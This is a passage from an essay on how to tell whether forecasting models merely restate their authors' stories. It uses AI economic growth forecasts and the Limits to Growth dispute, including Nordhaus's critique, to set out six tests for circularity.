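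The survey is better evidence on this question than a table of published forecasts, because it asked everyone about the same AI. Published forecasts each assume a different path for AI, so comparing their results mixes disagreement about AI with disagreement about its economic effects. Economists' growth forecasts do depend on the AI scenario. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and thought it could raise growth a lot, but they disagreed on how much. Anyone testing a scenario should therefore vary both the path of AI and the economic model, because varying only one can hide disagreement about the other.

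The largest figures in Cunningham's list also need care. Korinek and Suh's 18% is the growth that follows if AI automates all work within 20 years, so it doesn't contradict a forecaster who thinks that won't happen. GATE's 30% comes from its default settings, and Ege Erdil, its lead author, has said he doesn't expect such growth in the United States over the next ten years. This gap is mildly reassuring because it suggests he didn't tune the model to match his beliefs.

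### The dispute over The Limits to Growth

Long before AI scenarios, economists and modellers argued about whether models were circular. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), written for the Club of Rome by a Massachusetts Institute of Technology team under Dennis Meadows, used a computer model that linked population, food, industry, natural resources and pollution. The model built on earlier work by Jay Forrester. In its standard run, population and industry grew exponentially and then collapsed before 2100.

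The team wrote that collapse followed under every assumption it had tested. The economist William Nordhaus thought it had tested the wrong ones. In an interview with Oltmans (1974), in *On Growth*, he made three objections, mainly to Forrester's version:

- The model has population growing faster as people get richer, whereas nearly every study finds that it slows.
- Nobody in the model invents anything, although output per unit of input had been rising by 1.5% to 3% a year for a century.
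- Prices don't exist, so firms never economise or switch materials when something becomes scarce.

He said that changing the population assumption alone, in a simplified copy of the model, gave entirely different results.

The team published a new edition in 1992 with much the same model. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, listed four conditions, each of which guarantees stagnation or decline when technology stands still:

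1. Production needs a natural resource that is running out and has no substitute.
2. Food needs land, which is fixed.
3. Population grows whenever incomes rise above subsistence.
4. Pollution rises in step with output, and too much of it is catastrophic.

All four conditions hold in the model. The team's sensitivity runs doubled the stock of resources, doubled farm output or removed the limits on pollution, and Nordhaus pointed out that none of these changes removes the conditions. Doubling a resource adds little time when use keeps growing. Forrester's model started with enough resources to last 400 years at current use. If use grows 3% a year, they last about 85 years, and doubling the stock extends that to only about 107.

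Nordhaus then reduced the argument to one equation. With his figures for how much labour, resources and capital contribute to output, growth in output per person is

$$g = 1.25h - 0.25n - 0.125\mu$$

where $h$ is the rate of technological progress, $n$ is population growth and $\mu$ is the share of the remaining resources that people use each year. He set $n$ to 1% and $\mu$ to 0.5%. Without technological progress, output per person shrinks by 0.31% a year and is 27% lower after a century. With progress of 1% a year, it grows 0.94% a year and is two and a half times as high. The turning point is 0.25% a year, and rich countries had managed 1% to 2%.

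Nordhaus's equation showed that the team had settled the outcome by leaving out technological progress. It didn't prove that growth will continue, and Nordhaus didn't claim that it did. He accepted that even perfect markets couldn't prevent decline if one of his four conditions held, and that whether one did was an empirical question.

A group at the University of Sussex examined the model sector by sector in *Models of Doom* (1973). *Malthus in, Malthus out?* (Julien and Freeman, 1974), by two of the group's members, summarised the criticisms. The modelling team had assumed that industrial equipment lasts 14 years. When it tried 21, the model showed the world collapsing in 1970, so the team concluded that 14 was probably right. The result could also have meant that the equations were wrong, though it is reasonable to reject a value that implies a disaster that never happened. The model also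 held the ratio of industrial capital to output at 3 everywhere, though the economist Simon Kuznets had found values from 2 to 8.

In the model, relieving one shortage usually brought on another problem, as when new resources led to more industry and then more pollution. The Sussex group therefore changed several assumptions at once, adding resources from the oceans, more recycling, longer-lasting goods, stricter pollution control and better farming. Population then kept growing until at least 2150. This refuted the claim that collapse was unavoidable, but the result followed from the group's optimistic assumptions. *Critical approaches to innovation and alternative policy models for innovation* (2025) observes that the critics held a belief of their own, that enough social and technical progress could overcome the limits. Julien and Freeman themselves called the predicted catastrophe one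 possible future.

Forrester told Oltmans that most reviewers had misunderstood the work or didn't want to face the issues it raised. Dennis Meadows (2015), in *Growing, Growing, Gone*, answered the charge of circularity more directly. He said the team assumed that limits exist and worked out what followed, and never claimed to prove them. Donella Meadows, a co-author, wrote 16 years after publication that *The Limits to Growth* was about choice and had made no predictions, although it did say that physical laws make some choices impossible.

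The book made stronger claims than these replies suggest. According to Nordhaus, the 1972 text says that without major change, population and industrial growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". Dennis Meadows also said in 2015 that the forecasts had generally come true, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the team never made any. The model is still valid as an account of what follows from fixed limits and no new technology, but its critics were right that it gave no reason to believe those assumptions.

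### Six tests for circularity

A tester can begin by tracing every parameter to its source and labelling it as measured, estimated by people with no stake in the story, guessed by the story's author, or copied from the story. The model fails if its result depends on parameters that were guessed by the author or copied from the story. The tester has to follow each citation back to the original source, because a figure can pass through several papers without anyone checking it. In Cunningham's list, the forecasts from the International Monetary Fund and the Penn Wharton Budget Model both use the 23% from the computer vision study that Acemoglu used. The Bank for International Settlements based its 1.5 points partly on a Goldman Sachs forecast that is also in the list. The list's fourteen forecasts therefore represent far fewer independent opinions.

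Next, people who reject the story should set the ranges for its inputs. *The Limits to Growth* varied the inputs its authors were unsure about, but not the ones their critics disputed. If the story appears throughout the author's range for an input and nowhere in the critics' range, the model has only passed on the author's opinion about that input. AI 2027's takeoff comes close to failing this test, because it takes nine months with Kokotajlo and Lifland's value for the return to software research but two to seven years with the central estimates from past data. Acemoglu's forecast does better. Even with Aghion and Bunel's inputs, AI adds less than 1% a year, so within his formula the conclusion that growth won't be explosive doesn't depend on whose inputs one uses.

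That result still depends on the formula, so a tester should also change the form of the equations. Nordhaus's equation has an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the elasticity is below 1, resources eventually hold back everything else, and technological progress has to exceed $n + \mu$ for living standards to keep rising. With his figures, the threshold rises from 0.25% to 1.5% a year, which is in the middle of the historical range, so his comfortable margin came largely from the choice of equation. A story fails this test if it appears under one form and disappears under another that fits the past equally well, as happened with titotal's six curves. A tester can also look for settings that produce the opposite outcome, since the structure decided the result if there are none.

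A model should have far fewer adjustable parameters than independent facts to match, so that the modeller has little room for tuning. There are usually fewer independent facts than data points. A quantity that has grown at a steady rate for ten years supplies only two facts, its level and its rate, however often people measured it. Five such series, say for chips, spending, revenue, algorithms and time horizons, supply ten. Davidson's takeoff model has 16 main parameters. If all of them were free, a modeller could match all ten facts and still have six parameters left to produce whatever future they wanted. Parameters set by outside evidence don't count as free. Nordhaus preferred models of one or two equations for a related reason. He thought nobody could understand a model like Forrester's, which has 43 nonlinear relations.

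A stricter test is to fit the model to early data and see whether it predicts later data. The model fails if it does no better than a simple trend line. The Sussex group tried something similar by running Forrester's model backwards from 1970, and got a larger population in 1880 than in their own day. Meadows replied that the exercise was meaningless because it reversed every cause and effect, so that deaths added people. He had a point, because running a model backwards magnifies small errors if its forward runs reach similar results from different starting points. Starting the model in 1880 and running it forwards avoids the problem.

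The later data must also come from a period for which the story and its rivals predict different outcomes. In the standard run, growth continues for decades before any collapse, so accurate figures for those decades aren't evidence that a collapse is coming. The predictions graded so far for AI 2027 have the same weakness. The 1992 edition did make predictions that later data could distinguish from continued growth. By Nordhaus's account, its baseline had food production per person peaking in 1994 and falling 40% over the next three decades, and industrial production per person peaking around 2010. Both have continued to rise.

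In the last test, before anyone runs the model, the author writes down which result would change the story and by how much, for instance that the date will move if the model gives it less than a 10% chance. The author fails if they respond to every surprising result by changing the model and never the story. The 1972 team said it didn't expect further revisions to alter its broad conclusions, which left readers with no result that would count against those conclusions. AI 2027 didn't say how implausible 2027 had to look before the story would change.

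Forecasters who predict modest effects should make the same commitment, though they may have to tie it to an input to their forecast. Acemoglu's predicted effect of 0.07% a year is too small to see in productivity statistics, so no year's figures could show that his forecast was wrong. He could instead commit to raising it if firms were profitably automating more than 23% of exposed tasks before 2034. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) applies this approach to the full range of forecasts, from 0.1% to 30% a year. It traces the spread to three assumptions, each of which implies predictions that people can already check.

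### When exposing the assumptions is enough

A model that fails all of these tests can still be useful, because building it requires writing the assumptions down. Even Nordhaus gave the MIT team credit for making explicit and quantitative what had been vague in the public's mind. After the model was published in 1972, someone who disagreed with a pessimist about growth could dispute a specific assumption, such as the population equation.

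Earth4All (2024) defends a more recent world model mainly in this way. It says that the model isn't the truth, and that the team built it to keep a book's verbal argument consistent and in order. It adds that anyone who dislikes the assumptions should build another model. Critics shouldn't have to do that. Nordhaus didn't need his own model of the world to show what happens when technology improves, and a reader who doubts one number should be able to change it and run the model again.

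Critics can't tell whether a model only restates the story unless the authors publish the model. Purvis, in *The Limits to Growth*, cites an argument that the book lost scientific influence because the full technical report came out two years later, after people had already taken sides. Twenty years on, Nordhaus still had to work out the new edition's equations from a computer program the authors sent him. The AI Futures Project released its code with AI 2027, so titotal could find faults in it within a few months.

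An open model may not change many minds. After four decades of modelling, Dennis Meadows said that models mostly give arguments to people who already agree with their conclusions. But an open model lets a critic name the exact assumption in dispute. That is enough for a consistency check, which is meant to show only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. To give readers a reason to expect AI 2027's fast takeoff, Kokotajlo and Lifland would need evidence for the return to software research that they assume, and it would have to come from someone other than the people who wrote the story.
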